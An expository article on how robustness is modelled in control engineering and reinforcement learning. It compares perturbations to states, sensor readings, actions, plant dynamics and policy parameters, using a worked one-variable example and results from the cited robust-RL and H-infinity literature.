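# Perturbing policy parameters, states or controls as models of robustness in control and reinforcement learning

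## Feedback loops, policies and what a robustness model specifies

In control engineering and reinforcement learning, robustness is the ability of an automatic decision rule to keep working when conditions differ from those its designers assumed. Control engineers design rules that hold an aircraft level or keep a chemical reactor within safe limits, usually starting from a mathematical model of the machine. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its decision rule by trial and error, often in a simulator, guided by a numerical score. Most work on robustness in both fields varies conditions outside the rule, such as wind pushing the aircraft, a sensor misreading, a motor delivering less force than commanded, or the real machine being heavier than the simulated one. A smaller body of work keeps those conditions fixed and alters the stored numbers that make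 up the rule.

Whether perturbing policy parameters, states or controls is a sensible way to model robustness depends on what the perturbation represents, how large it should be, and whether a policy that works under it also works under the failures that happen in use.

### The parts of the loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, and reinforcement learning researchers call it the *environment*. Its *state* is the set of quantities that describe its condition at a given moment. For a cart with a pole balanced on it, these are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The *policy*, or controller, is the rule that turns sensor readings of the state into an action. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) compare the two vocabularies and argue that the fields share one underlying problem.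 But a control engineer typically writes the next state as a fixed function of the present state and action, plus a separate term for outside disturbances. A reinforcement learning researcher writes it as a random draw whose probabilities depend on the state and action, and those probabilities usually include the effect of disturbances. The engineer's form makes it easier to ask how large a disturbance the policy can tolerate.

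*Policy parameters* are the stored numbers that determine the policy. The simplest policies have one, a feedback gain, which sets how strongly the action responds to the state. *Toward a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats control design in general as a search over such numbers. These are a matrix of gains for a linear policy and the weights for a neural network.

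The plant and policy form a *closed loop*, because each action changes the state and therefore the next observation. Open-loop control instead carries out a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever happens. A closed loop is *stable* around a target state if the plant, once near the target, stays near it. It is *asymptotically stable* if the plant also converges to the target.

Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its *return*, the total reward over a run. A reward t steps ahead is usually multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Control engineers more often minimise the total cost, which is the same calculation with the sign reversed.

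### A plant with one number

A very small plant is enough to show all of this. Its state is a single number x, which should be zero, and it obeys

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the action and w is a push from outside. With no action and no push, the state grows by 20% a step, so a plant that starts at 10 reaches about 62 after ten steps. The policy is u = −k x, with the single parameter k = 0.5. Substituting it gives the closed loop

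x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + w(t).

Each step now leaves 70% of the previous state, and a start at 10 has shrunk to about 0.28 after ten steps.

If the plant starts at exactly 10 and nothing disturbs it, an open-loop plan with the prepared actions −5, −3.5, −2.45 and so on produces the same ten steps. If the true start is 10.1, the prepared actions do not correct for the extra 0.1, which grows by 20% a step and reaches 3.8 after twenty steps. In the closed loop, the same error shrinks along with the rest of the state.

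Larger linear plants have the same structure, which Hu and colleagues write as x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) with u = −K x, where A, B and K are matrices. Without disturbances, the state decays to zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of A − BK, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the small example, the spectral radius is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.

An unstable system can still have a finite return. Suppose the reward at each step is −x², which penalizes distance from zero. Starting from 10 with no discounting, the closed loop has a return of about −196, while the uncontrolled plant's losses add up without limit. With a discount factor of 0.6, the uncontrolled plant has a finite return of about −735, even though its state still grows without limit, because the discount shrinks the later losses faster than they grow. Anyone claiming that a policy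 is robust therefore has to specify whether they mean stability or return.

### Where an error can enter

An error can enter the example in four places while the plant's law of motion stays as designed. In the table, v is an error in the reading of x, d is an error added to the action, and δ is an error in k. Each row has one error and sets the others to zero.

| What changes | Example of a cause | Closed loop with the error |
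|---|---|---|
| The state, by a push w | A gust of wind | x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + w(t) |
| The observation, which becomes x + v | A miscalibrated sensor | x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) − 0.5 v(t) |
| The action, which becomes u + d | A motor that over- or undershoots | x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + d(t) |
| The parameter, which becomes 0.5 + δ | Rounding of the stored number | x(t+1) = (0.7 − δ) x(t) |

A constant push of 1 holds the state at 3.33 instead of zero. A constant action error of 1 has the same effect because the action adds directly to the state in this plant. The two may not match in a machine with more state variables than motors, because a gust can hit a variable that no motor moves directly.

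An *observation perturbation* affects the state indirectly, one step later, by changing the policy's action. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) separates it from changes to the dynamics because it does not directly change the true state. If the sensor always reads 1 too high, the policy keeps correcting for an excess that is not there, and the state settles at −1.67.

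The *parameter perturbation* differs from the other three errors because δ multiplies the state instead of adding to it. An error in k therefore has no effect when the state is zero, but an error of 0.1 shifts the action by 1 when the state is 10. An error in k also changes the effect of the other errors. For example, with k at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the constant push of 1 holds the state at 5 rather than 3.33. A large enough δ makes the loop unstable, which no bounded push can do here.

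The remaining number, 1.2, belongs to the plant. An error in it is *dynamics uncertainty*, a difference between the real law of motion and the one assumed in design or training. Much of robust reinforcement learning concerns such errors. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows what the field covers with a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks. Its software can disturb what the learner observes (including the reward), the action on its way to the plant, and the plant and its surroundings, for example by lengthening a robot's torso from 0.3 to 0.5. It has no component that disturbs the policy's parameters.

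### Four choices that define a robustness model

A *robustness model* specifies what changes, how to measure the size of the change, whether the change stays fixed for a run or varies from step to step, and whether it is random or the worst possible. The description "robust to wind" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how strong the wind is, how long it lasts, or whether it blows at random or in the worst possible way.

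The previous section's table covers what can change, but how a model measures the size of a change also matters. Suppose we limit every push in the example to at most 1. The worst sequence then drives the state towards 3.33. H-infinity control, a standard method of robust design, instead limits the sum of the squared pushes over the whole run. If that sum is at most 1, a single push of 1 reaches the limit, and no sequence can take the state from zero past 1.40. The worst outcomes differ by a factor of more than two, although both models limit the disturbance to "size 1".

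The size of a perturbation is measured differently for other quantities. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) uses a "robustness budget" to limit how far the probabilities of the next state can move from their assumed values, and the user chooses which distance between probability distributions to use. A change to policy parameters might be measured by the absolute error in each parameter, the percentage error in each, or the length of the vector of all the changes. For a single parameter, these are easy to convert, since an error of 0.1 in k is also an error of 20%. But for a network whose weights differ greatly in magnitude, these measures allow very different changes.

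A robustness model also specifies when perturbations occur and whether they persist. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) tests both temporary and lasting changes on the cart and pole, where the policy can only push left or right with a set force. In one test, the simulator has a fixed probability at each step of replacing the chosen push with a random one. Other tests change the strength of the push or the length of the pole. The pole's length stays the same between steps, so a policy that can infer the mismatch from the motion could in principle adapt to it. The random replacements give the policy no constant error to learn. Gu and colleagues show that the frequency of perturbations also matters: on a simulated four-legged robot, false state readings every 100 steps hurt the policy more than false readings every 500.

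The last choice is whether disturbances are random or chosen by an adversary. Suppose a coin toss decides at each step whether the push in the running example is +1 or −1. The pushes partly cancel, and the state typically strays about 1.4 from zero. It can exceed 3 only after at least six pushes of +1 in a row, so the chance of this at any given step is no more than 1 in 64. An adversary under the same limit can choose +1 every time and is certain to push the state above 3. Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison with the four-legged robot by having a large language model choose the disturbance to the observed state, with its level kept between 0.2 and 0.8. Performance fell further than under uniform random noise from the same range. A language model is not a perfect adversary, so the worst case may be worse still.

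*Worst-case* models give the stronger guarantee, but guarding against the worst case can be too strict. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and points to less conservative methods that average over only part of the range of possible plants. The choice depends on the deployment. Treating the environment as an opponent makes more sense when someone might tamper with an aircraft's sensors than when the only disturbance is weather.

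These choices describe only the disturbance. In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness as the relative stability of a "target" under specific interventions on a "modifier". Hornischer (2026) takes up this analysis in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*. The modifier is whatever changes, and the interventions have a limited range. Freiesleben and Grote add that the target needs a tolerance, the amount of deterioration the user will accept, which depends on the application. They would allow less deterioration in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. For a policy, the target is stability or return. The claim "robust to errors of 0.1 in k" is therefore incomplete without a target and a tolerance, such as "the return falls by no more than 5%".

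### When a robustness model is meaningful

A model can be perfectly precise and still have nothing to do with any machine. To be meaningful it has to meet three conditions.

A robustness model must describe a failure that happens, or stand in for one through a proved or measured link. Gusts of wind happen, so modeling them needs no further justification. Changes to a neural network's weights often do, because many deployed policies run with exactly the weights that training produced. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, state a proposition that could provide such a link: if no change to the weights up to a certain overall length alters the return, then the policy also withstands worst-case changes to its actions, up to some other size, at every step. On this argument, weight changes can stand in for action errors, which do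 occur, even if the weights never drift. This justification fails if the proof is wrong or covers only action errors too small to matter.

Researchers in the two fields tend to want different evidence for such a link. According to Vernade and colleagues, a valuable contribution in control usually comes with a mathematical guarantee about the closed loop, whereas reinforcement learning researchers judge success mostly by performance on standard benchmarks. A guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, but the real plant may violate them. Benchmark results need fewer assumptions but cover only the cases tested.

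A robustness model must also let engineers set the size of the disturbance from facts about the deployment. Weather records give the strength of gusts, and a sensor's data sheet gives its error. If a chip stores k to the nearest 0.01, the rounding error is at most 0.005. A limit on the distance between two probability distributions is harder to set, because no instrument measures that distance and someone has to estimate it from records of the real plant. A limit on the overall length of a change to thousands of weights is hard to set for the same reason. A researcher may pick the length that gives the best results in training, which is a reasonable way to tune an algorithm but isn't evidence that the deployed policy will face changes of that size.

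Finally, passing the test must predict success in use. In the running example, which gain is better depends on where the noise enters. Under independent random pushes with a standard deviation of 1, the state's standard deviation is 1.0 with k = 1.2, which cancels the whole state in one step, and 1.4 with k = 0.5. If the same noise affects the sensor instead, the order reverses, with 1.2 for the higher gain and 0.7 for the lower, because a policy that responds strongly to the state responds just as strongly to errors in reading it. An engineer who tested only against pushes would choose k = 1.2, which is the worse policy on a plant with a poor sensor. Gu and colleagues see the same problem in robust reinforcement learning, and attribute part of the vulnerability of existing policies to designs that address a single type of disruption.

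## Disturbances to states, observations, controls and dynamics

Each of the standard robustness models has a precise definition, but the definition doesn't always match the failure that prompted it.

### Pushes from outside: H-infinity control

H-infinity control deals with disturbances such as gusts, whose timing nobody can predict. The engineer first picks an output z to keep small, usually the state and the action together. The *energy* of a signal is the sum of its squared values over the run. A policy achieves level g if, starting from a state of zero,

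Σ z(t)² ≤ g² Σ w(t)²

for every disturbance w with finite energy. The smallest such g is the *H-infinity norm* of the closed loop. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, use the equivalent definition for linear systems, which is the largest amplification at any frequency. With k = 0.5 and x alone as the output, the running example amplifies slow pushes most, by up to 1/0.3 = 3.33.

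The same requirement has the form of a game. The policy tries to make Σ z² − g² Σ w² small, and an opponent who controls w tries to make it large. The opponent pays for every push, and a lower g makes pushes cheaper. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives the best linear policy for this game. For the running example, with z² = x² + u², the calculation reduces to

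P = 1 + 1.44 M/(1 + M), M = P g²/(g² − P), k = 1.2 M/(1 + M).

P is the cost of starting one unit from zero, and M is that cost after the opponent's next push. The solution requires P < g². Otherwise, the opponent's gain from a push can exceed the penalty for it, and the opponent can push without limit.

| Design goal | Gain k | H-infinity norm | Average cost per step under random pushes of variance 1 |
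|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 0.79 | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| Level g = 2 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| Lowest possible norm | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.44 |

The most cautious policy costs 25% more than the least cautious one when the pushes are merely random.

### A wrong model of the plant: robust decision processes

Reinforcement learning's probabilistic description of the plant, together with the rewards, is called a *Markov decision process* (MDP). A *robust MDP* replaces the next-state probabilities p(s′|s, a) with a set of candidates and looks for the policy π with the best worst-case return:

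max over π of the minimum over p in the set of J(π, p),

where J is the expected return. The policy still observes the true state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, consider this model suitable for changes in physical parameters such as mass and length.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a common version of the set. For each state and action, it contains every distribution whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the training plant's distribution is at most ε. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. They also assume *rectangularity*, which means the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for any other. Dynamic programming can then solve the problem one step at a time.

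Rectangular uncertainty sets also include plants that could not exist. An opponent could make a robot heavy whenever it lifts a leg and light whenever it lands, whereas an unexpected load adds the same mass throughout. Kim and Sreenath point out that randomising the mass once per run is therefore a weaker test than the rectangular worst case.

In the running example, a uniform KL limit behaves like a limit on pushes, even though it is meant to represent errors in the plant. Suppose the pushes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. A limit of ε = 0.5 then lets an opponent shift the average next state by at most 1, wherever the state is. But if the plant's coefficient is 1.6 instead of 1.2, the next state shifts by 0.4x, which exceeds the limit once x is more than 2.5 from zero. That coefficient would make the loop unstable, yet the limit excludes it far from zero, where it does the most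 damage. Letting ε grow with the state would fix this, but someone would have to work out how fast it should grow.

### False readings

Zhang and colleagues motivate the *state-adversarial MDP* with the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates and may hit a wall because the coordinates are slightly off. In this model, an adversary replaces the true state s with a reading ν(s) from an allowed set B(s), such as all readings within the sensor's error. The policy chooses its action from ν(s), but the next state depends on the true state s and that action. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this model from the robust MDP because researchers use the term "robust reinforcement learning" for both.

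Under standard conditions, a rectangular robust MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, but a state-adversarial MDP may not, at least among policies that react only to the current reading. This is because doing better from one state can mean doing worse from another. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an opponent gets no reward when the opponent falsifies the readings, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

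They also prove a limit on the damage. The loss of return is at most

α × (the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that a false reading can cause),

where the change is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. This is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no policy can lose more than 200 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if false readings change the action probabilities by less than about 1%. For a deterministic policy, any change of action counts as a distance of 1. The theorem has been more useful as a reason to penalise such changes during training, which made policies more robust to strong attacks in their experiments.

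### Altered actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two processes in which the plant may not receive the action a that the policy chose. In the *probabilistic* version, an opponent's action ā replaces a with probability α. This is meant to represent an abrupt disturbance, such as someone shoving the robot. In the *noisy* version, the plant receives (1 − α)a + αā at every step. This represents a persistent force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

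The probabilistic version is a special case of the robust MDP, since swapping the action with probability α amounts to changing the transition probabilities and rewards. The probabilistic version always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the noisy version may require a policy that randomises.

The noisy version adds a force and also weakens every action by multiplying it by 1 − α. In the running example, this lowers the effective gain from 0.5 to 0.45 when α = 0.1, and to 0.2 when α = 0.6. With a gain of 0.2, the state no longer returns to zero, even if the opponent's action is always zero.

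Both versions need only the number α, so the user does not have to specify a set of plants. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity also rules out many worst cases. On a simulated one-legged robot with masses not used in training, the probabilistic version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version's performance showed no clear relation to α. On a pole-balancing task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the opponent was too strong for the policy to learn the task at all.

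Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, use a simpler disturbance. The opponent adds an error δ to the action, with each component at most ε in size. They don't train a second network to find the worst errors. Their method instead learns an estimate Q of the worst-case return directly, from the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ min over δ of E Q(s′, a′ + δ) ],

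where R is the reward and a′ is the policy's next action. The minimum allows for errors that do little immediate harm but lead to a bad state later. Such planning makes a large difference. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a policy from the standard algorithm PPO scored 2,964 without errors, 2,429 with random errors and −114 with planned errors of the same maximum size. The new method's policy scored 3,135, 2,588 and 523.

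### Can forces stand in for mass and friction?

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, treat an error in the model as an extra force. Higher friction at test time, for example, is a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. Nobody can list every way a robot might differ from its simulator, so they train a second network, the adversary, to apply the forces to the simulated robot that most harm the policy's performance. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. They train the two networks in turn, holding one fixed while the other improves. They describe this as a form of H-infinity control, with neural networks as the two players.

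The designers choose where the adversary can push, such as the foot of a one-legged robot, and how hard. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. When they changed the mass or friction after training, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward than ordinary ones, even though training had exposed them only to pushes.

The algebra supports the premise, provided the disturbance can depend on the state. Raising the coefficient in the running example from 1.2 to 1.3 has exactly the same effect as a push of w(t) = 0.1 x(t). In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for a robot. They split each term in the equations of motion (inertia, gravity, contact, motors) into its assumed value and an error, then collect the errors on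 one side. Together, the errors amount to an extra joint torque that depends on the robot's state.

To reproduce a changed mass, the substitute force must therefore vary with the state in the right way. A force limited to 1 can reproduce the coefficient 1.3 only while x is between -10 and 10. The adversary of Pinto and colleagues observes the state, but its force is limited and it pushes only at the chosen points. An adversary that can push only the foot may not be able to imitate a heavier torso, whose force acts at the torso.

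Cha and colleagues compared three ways of training a 100 kg humanoid robot to walk. One randomised physical parameters such as mass and friction, and another applied random forces. The third applied torques from a small neural network that took the robot's state as input and had new random weights in each run. The team then simulated 2,048 walks per method with varied physical parameters.

| Training | Success within the original parameter ranges | Success with wider ranges |
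|---|---|---|
| Random forces | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Randomised parameters | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| State-dependent torques | 99.7% | 98.4% |

Training with random forces thus prepared policies worst for changed parameters, but it prepared them better than randomised parameters did for effects that the simulator had left out. On the real robot, every policy trained with randomised parameters fell while crossing a soft gym mat. Policies trained with random forces had mixed results, and all those trained with state-dependent torques crossed the mat.

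Kim and Sreenath tested a learned adversary, which none of these methods used, on a simulated quadrotor with a load hanging from a cable. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The test doubled both limits and the range of random forces and torques. Policies crashed in 40% of flights after ordinary PPO training, 25% after training against the learned adversary of Pinto and colleagues, and 12% after training with randomised dynamics. Learned forces helped, but less than varying the dynamics directly. The sample size is unclear, because the stated 20 episodes can't produce a rate of 12%.

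Kim and Sreenath's own method had no crashes. It trains on several simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those where the policy does worst. For each step, it also weights each possible next state by e^(−ηV), where V is the expected return from that state, so worse states count for more. The single number η replaces a search through every distribution within the KL limit. When the load and cable stayed within the training ranges, the method's average tracking error was 7.6 cm, close to PPO's 7.5 cm.

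### Signals from outside and errors inside the loop

A constant push d only shifts the point where the running example settles, to d/0.3. If the coefficient rises from 1.2 to 1.6, the closed loop becomes x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t), and any nonzero state grows without limit, even with no push. In a real machine with limited motors, a push alone can also cause loss of control. If the coefficient is still 1.2 and the action can't exceed 10, a single push that takes the state beyond 50 is enough, because the plant then adds more at each step than the motor can remove.

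The H-infinity norm connects the two kinds of error. The running example amplifies pushes by at most 1/0.3, and the loop stays stable if its coefficient rises by less than 0.3. This is an instance of the *small-gain theorem*, by which an error inside a stable loop can't destabilise it if the error's amplification multiplied by the loop's is below 1. Lowering the worst-case amplification of pushes therefore also protects against errors in the plant, which lowering the average cost under random pushes doesn't necessarily do.

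The classic example comes from *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control. The plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the policy must minimise an average of squared states and actions while seeing only noisy measurements. The optimal policy uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state, then applies the gain that would be best if the estimate were exact. That gain has guaranteed stability margins when the policy has access to the true state. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that the margins can be arbitrarily small when the policy uses the filter's estimate instead.

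In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether reinforcement learning has the same problem. They used a version of Doyle's plant, an unstable system with two state variables, only one of which the policy can measure. They trained a policy with four parameters, starting from 30,000 random settings and taking 100 gradient ascent steps on the reward from each.

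| Policy | Average cost | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQG optimum | 137,300 | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | ±0.070° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | ±0.331° |

The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which the loop's gain can be multiplied before the loop becomes unstable. In the running example, this range is 0.4 to 4.4. The *phase margin* is the corresponding tolerance for shifts in timing, expressed as an angle. Doyle's plant becomes unstable under the LQG optimum if the motor is 0.1% stronger than assumed, and under the learned policy if it is 1.1% stronger. More training data would not have made the learned policy more robust, because Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward and its gradient exactly.

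On this plant, training with stronger random pushes shrinks the margins. Venkataraman and Seiler attribute this to the difference between noise that enters from outside and uncertainty within the loop. The Kalman filter may explain how it happens. Stronger pushes make the filter's predictions less reliable while the sensor stays as good, so the filter follows the measurements more closely and the policy reacts to them more sharply. In the running example, which has no sensor noise, stronger pushes don't change the best policy, because doubling their variance doubles the average cost of every stable gain.

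Multiplying the action by 1 + δ before it reached the plant did work, with δ drawn at random between −b and b for each round of data collection. Venkataraman and Seiler tried values of b from 0 to 0.4, with 20 training runs for each. As b increased, the margins widened and the average cost rose.

They leave the theory to future work, but the running example suggests an explanation. An unstable loop has an infinite long-run cost, so a policy that is unstable for part of the range of δ has an infinite average cost, and training will reject it if the samples include those values of δ. Without the perturbation, any k between 0.2 and 2.2 gives a stable loop. With b = 0.4, only values between 0.33 and 1.57 are stable for every δ. Stronger pushes, by contrast, don't exclude any k between 0.2 and 2.2. The factor 1 + δ could represent either a fault in the motor or an error in the stored gain k, so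 for this policy a control disturbance and a parameter perturbation can be the same thing.

Venkataraman and Seiler found the same pattern on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. The learned policy had too few internal variables to reproduce the LQG optimum, but some training runs without perturbation still ended with very small margins, so small margins are not limited to the exact optimum. Lee and colleagues note that some plants have no robust controller. They also prove a lower bound on the extra cost of any linear controller learned from recorded data, and show that variants of the classic fragile examples can require a great deal of data. The bound holds even when the policy receives a longer history of observations.

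### The price in ordinary return

Robust training can worsen a neural network's performance by far more than the 25% in the H-infinity example. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained policies against the strongest false readings they could find. Without an attack, these policies scored 32% to 72% lower than ordinary ones on four simulated robots. Under attack, they scored much better than ordinary ones. On the two-legged Walker2d, their worst score across six attacks was 1,270, compared with 336 for ordinary policies.

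Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the training process. They consider only false readings that leave the best action unchanged, and under that restriction a single policy is optimal both with and without an opponent. Gradient methods tend to miss this policy because the strongest opponent lowers the scores of vulnerable policies so sharply that low-scoring regions separate mediocre robust policies from better ones, and training gets stuck at the mediocre ones. Li and colleagues instead train against a less damaging opponent, which picks the reading that most changes the policy's action probabilities rather than the one that most reduces its return. Combined with ordinary training, this produced a Walker2d policy that scored 4,732 without an attack and 2,699 in the worst case, compared with 4,662 and 336 for PPO. On two of the other robots, the method still earned 4% and 7% less than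 PPO without an attack.

This is good evidence that much of the loss on these benchmarks was avoidable, but not that robustness can always be achieved without loss. A GPS error can make a car appear to be on the wrong side of a wall, where the best action is different, and the restriction excludes such cases. Poor training also can't explain the 25% in the H-infinity example, where exact formulas give the best gain for each goal.

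Experiments with action errors provide similar evidence. When Nie and colleagues ran the two methods of Tessler and colleagues on Ant, the better one scored only 705 without errors, against 5,548 for the standard algorithm TD3. Tessler and colleagues had found that their methods improved ordinary performance on most tasks, but they compared them with an older algorithm. Nie and colleagues' own method scored 6,228. It learns from two estimates of the return, one with an opponent and one without, and when the two would change the policy's parameters in conflicting directions, it removes the conflicting part of each change. Without that step, the score fell to 5,587. Nie and colleagues tuned ε and the balance between the two estimates for each task.

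## What a parameter change does to the closed loop

A change to a linear policy's gains affects the state in the same way as a particular change to the plant. Suppose rounding turns the gain matrix K into K + D. The action becomes u = −(K + D)x, and the closed loop becomes

x(t+1) = (A − BK − BD) x(t) + w(t).

If the gains are right but the plant matrix is A + ΔA, the closed-loop matrix is A + ΔA − BK. Gains K + D on the original plant give the same matrix when ΔA = −BD, so an observer who sees only the state cannot tell a wrong gain from a wrong plant.

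In the running example, where B is 1, lowering k by 0.3 has the same effect as raising the plant's coefficient from 1.2 to 1.5. Either change turns x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) into x(t+1) = x(t), so the state stops shrinking.

The return can still differ if actions have a cost. The state shrinks by 20% a step both with k = 0.4 and with a coefficient of 1.3, but the policy with the wrong gain applies a force of 0.4x, while the policy on the wrong plant applies 0.5x. If each step has a cost of x² + u² and the state starts at 1, the total cost is 3.22 with the wrong gain and 3.47 on the wrong plant.

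### Only the directions that actions can reach

A plant with one state variable and one motor hides a restriction, which is that −BD can change the plant only in ways that an action could. Take a cart with position p and wheel speed v:

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 v(t), v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 u(t).

The action appears only in the second equation, so a gain error cannot change the first. With n state variables and m motors, the gain error D has m × n entries, and the plant matrix error ΔA has n × n. For a quadrotor model with 12 state variables and four motors, gain errors therefore span only 48 of the 144 dimensions in which the plant matrix could be wrong.

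Control theorists call a plant error *matched* if some action could produce the same change in the state. For linear plants, *Stabilization of Uncertain Discrete-time Linear System via Limited Information* (2015) writes the condition as ΔA = Bφ. Every gain error therefore acts as a matched plant error, and a matched error Bφ has the same effect on the state as the gain error D = −φ. *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation* (Sinha, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to nonlinear errors and gives quadrotors and cars as examples of machines with unmatched errors.

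Matched errors are easier to correct than unmatched ones, because a policy that knew the error could subtract it through its own action. Sinha and colleagues subtract a learned estimate of the matched part and treat the unmatched part as a bounded disturbance. Testing a linear policy with gain errors therefore covers only the part of dynamics uncertainty that a policy could in principle cancel.

### How far a gain can move

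The running example is stable when 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k must lie between 0.2 and 2.2. A policy with k = 0.5 therefore tolerates changes in k from −0.3 to +1.7. A policy with k = 1.2, the middle of the range, tolerates changes of up to 1 in either direction.

The cost rises well before the loop becomes unstable. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, derive an exact formula for the difference in cost between two gains on a plant without pushes. For the running example, started at 1 with a cost of x² + u² per step, changing k to k + δ changes the cost by

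S × [2Eδ + (1 + P) δ²], where E = k(1 + P) − 1.2P.

P is the total cost under the old gain, and S is the sum of the squared states under the new one.

| Gain | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0.79 (the optimum) | 1.95 |
| 0.50 | 2.45 |
| 0.40 | 3.22 |
| 0.30 | 5.74 |
| 0.21 | 52.5 |
| 0.20 | infinite |

Lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the cost by 31%. Lowering it by the same amount from the optimum raises the cost by 2%, because E is zero there. The factor in brackets stays modest throughout, but S grows without limit as the gain approaches 0.2, because the state takes ever longer to decay.

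With several parameters, the set of stabilizing gains can be nonconvex. Fazel and colleagues show that on some plants with three or more state variables, two gain matrices can both have a finite cost while their average has an infinite one. The closed loop can therefore stay stable under a parameter change but become unstable under half of it, so testing only the largest allowed changes can miss instability.

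The effect of an error in k also depends on whether the error stays fixed. Suppose a coin toss at every step raises or lowers k = 0.5 by 0.7. The closed loop then multiplies the state by either 0 or 1.4, so the state becomes zero the first time the multiplier is 0, and stays there. If the error instead always lowers k by 0.7, the multiplier is 1.4 at every step and the state grows without limit.

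*Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers, 2020) shows how a loop's tolerance of fresh random errors bounds its tolerance of fixed ones. A loop survives random errors if its average squared state still shrinks to zero. If a loop with factor a survives fresh zero-mean errors of variance α, the paper's lemma guarantees stability under any fixed error up to √(a² + α) − |a|. The loop in the running example survives fresh zero-mean errors in k with a standard deviation below 0.71. Surviving a standard deviation of 0.3 guarantees stability only under fixed errors up to 0.06. The true tolerance is 0.3, which the lemma's bound approaches only as the random errors approach the largest that the loop can survive.

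### The parameters of a neural network

Let π(s; θ) be the action that a policy with parameters θ takes in state s. A small change e to the parameters shifts the action by about

J(s) e,

where J(s) is the matrix of the action's derivatives with respect to the parameters. For u = −kx, J is −x, and the formula is exact. For a neural network, it is a first-order approximation.

The shift depends on the state. It is also correlated over time, because e stays the same for the whole run. Nearby states usually get similar shifts, and the shift is the same each time the plant returns to a given state.

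The shift may be zero where the system is at rest, as it is at x = 0 in the running example. With the policy u = −kx + b, however, an error in b shifts every action by the same amount, as a steady offset in a motor would.

*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) describes a steering network with 253 weights in which even such offsets cancel. The network's output depends on the difference between its responses to the situation and to the mirror image. When the tractor is driving straight along a straight path, the two responses are equal, so the network gives no steering command whatever its weights are. The output layer's bias never has any effect, and small errors in the four first-layer weights applied to the path's curvature have none near straight driving.

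Feedback carries each action shift forward into later states. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, tracks this with a matrix S(t), the sensitivity of the state at time t to the parameters (unrelated to the sum S above):

S(t+1) = Φ S(t) + Λ.

Φ is the matrix of the linearised closed loop, and Λ maps a parameter change e to its effect, through the action, on the next state. If both matrices settle to constant values and the loop is stable, the change shifts the state by about (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λ e.

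In the running example, a constant push of 1 holds the state at 3.33, where Φ is 0.7 and Λ is −3.33. The formula predicts that lowering k by 0.1 will raise the state by 1.11, to 4.44, but the state actually settles at 5. The prediction is too low because it treats Φ as fixed, but the lower gain changes Φ and so also weakens the correction of the shift itself.

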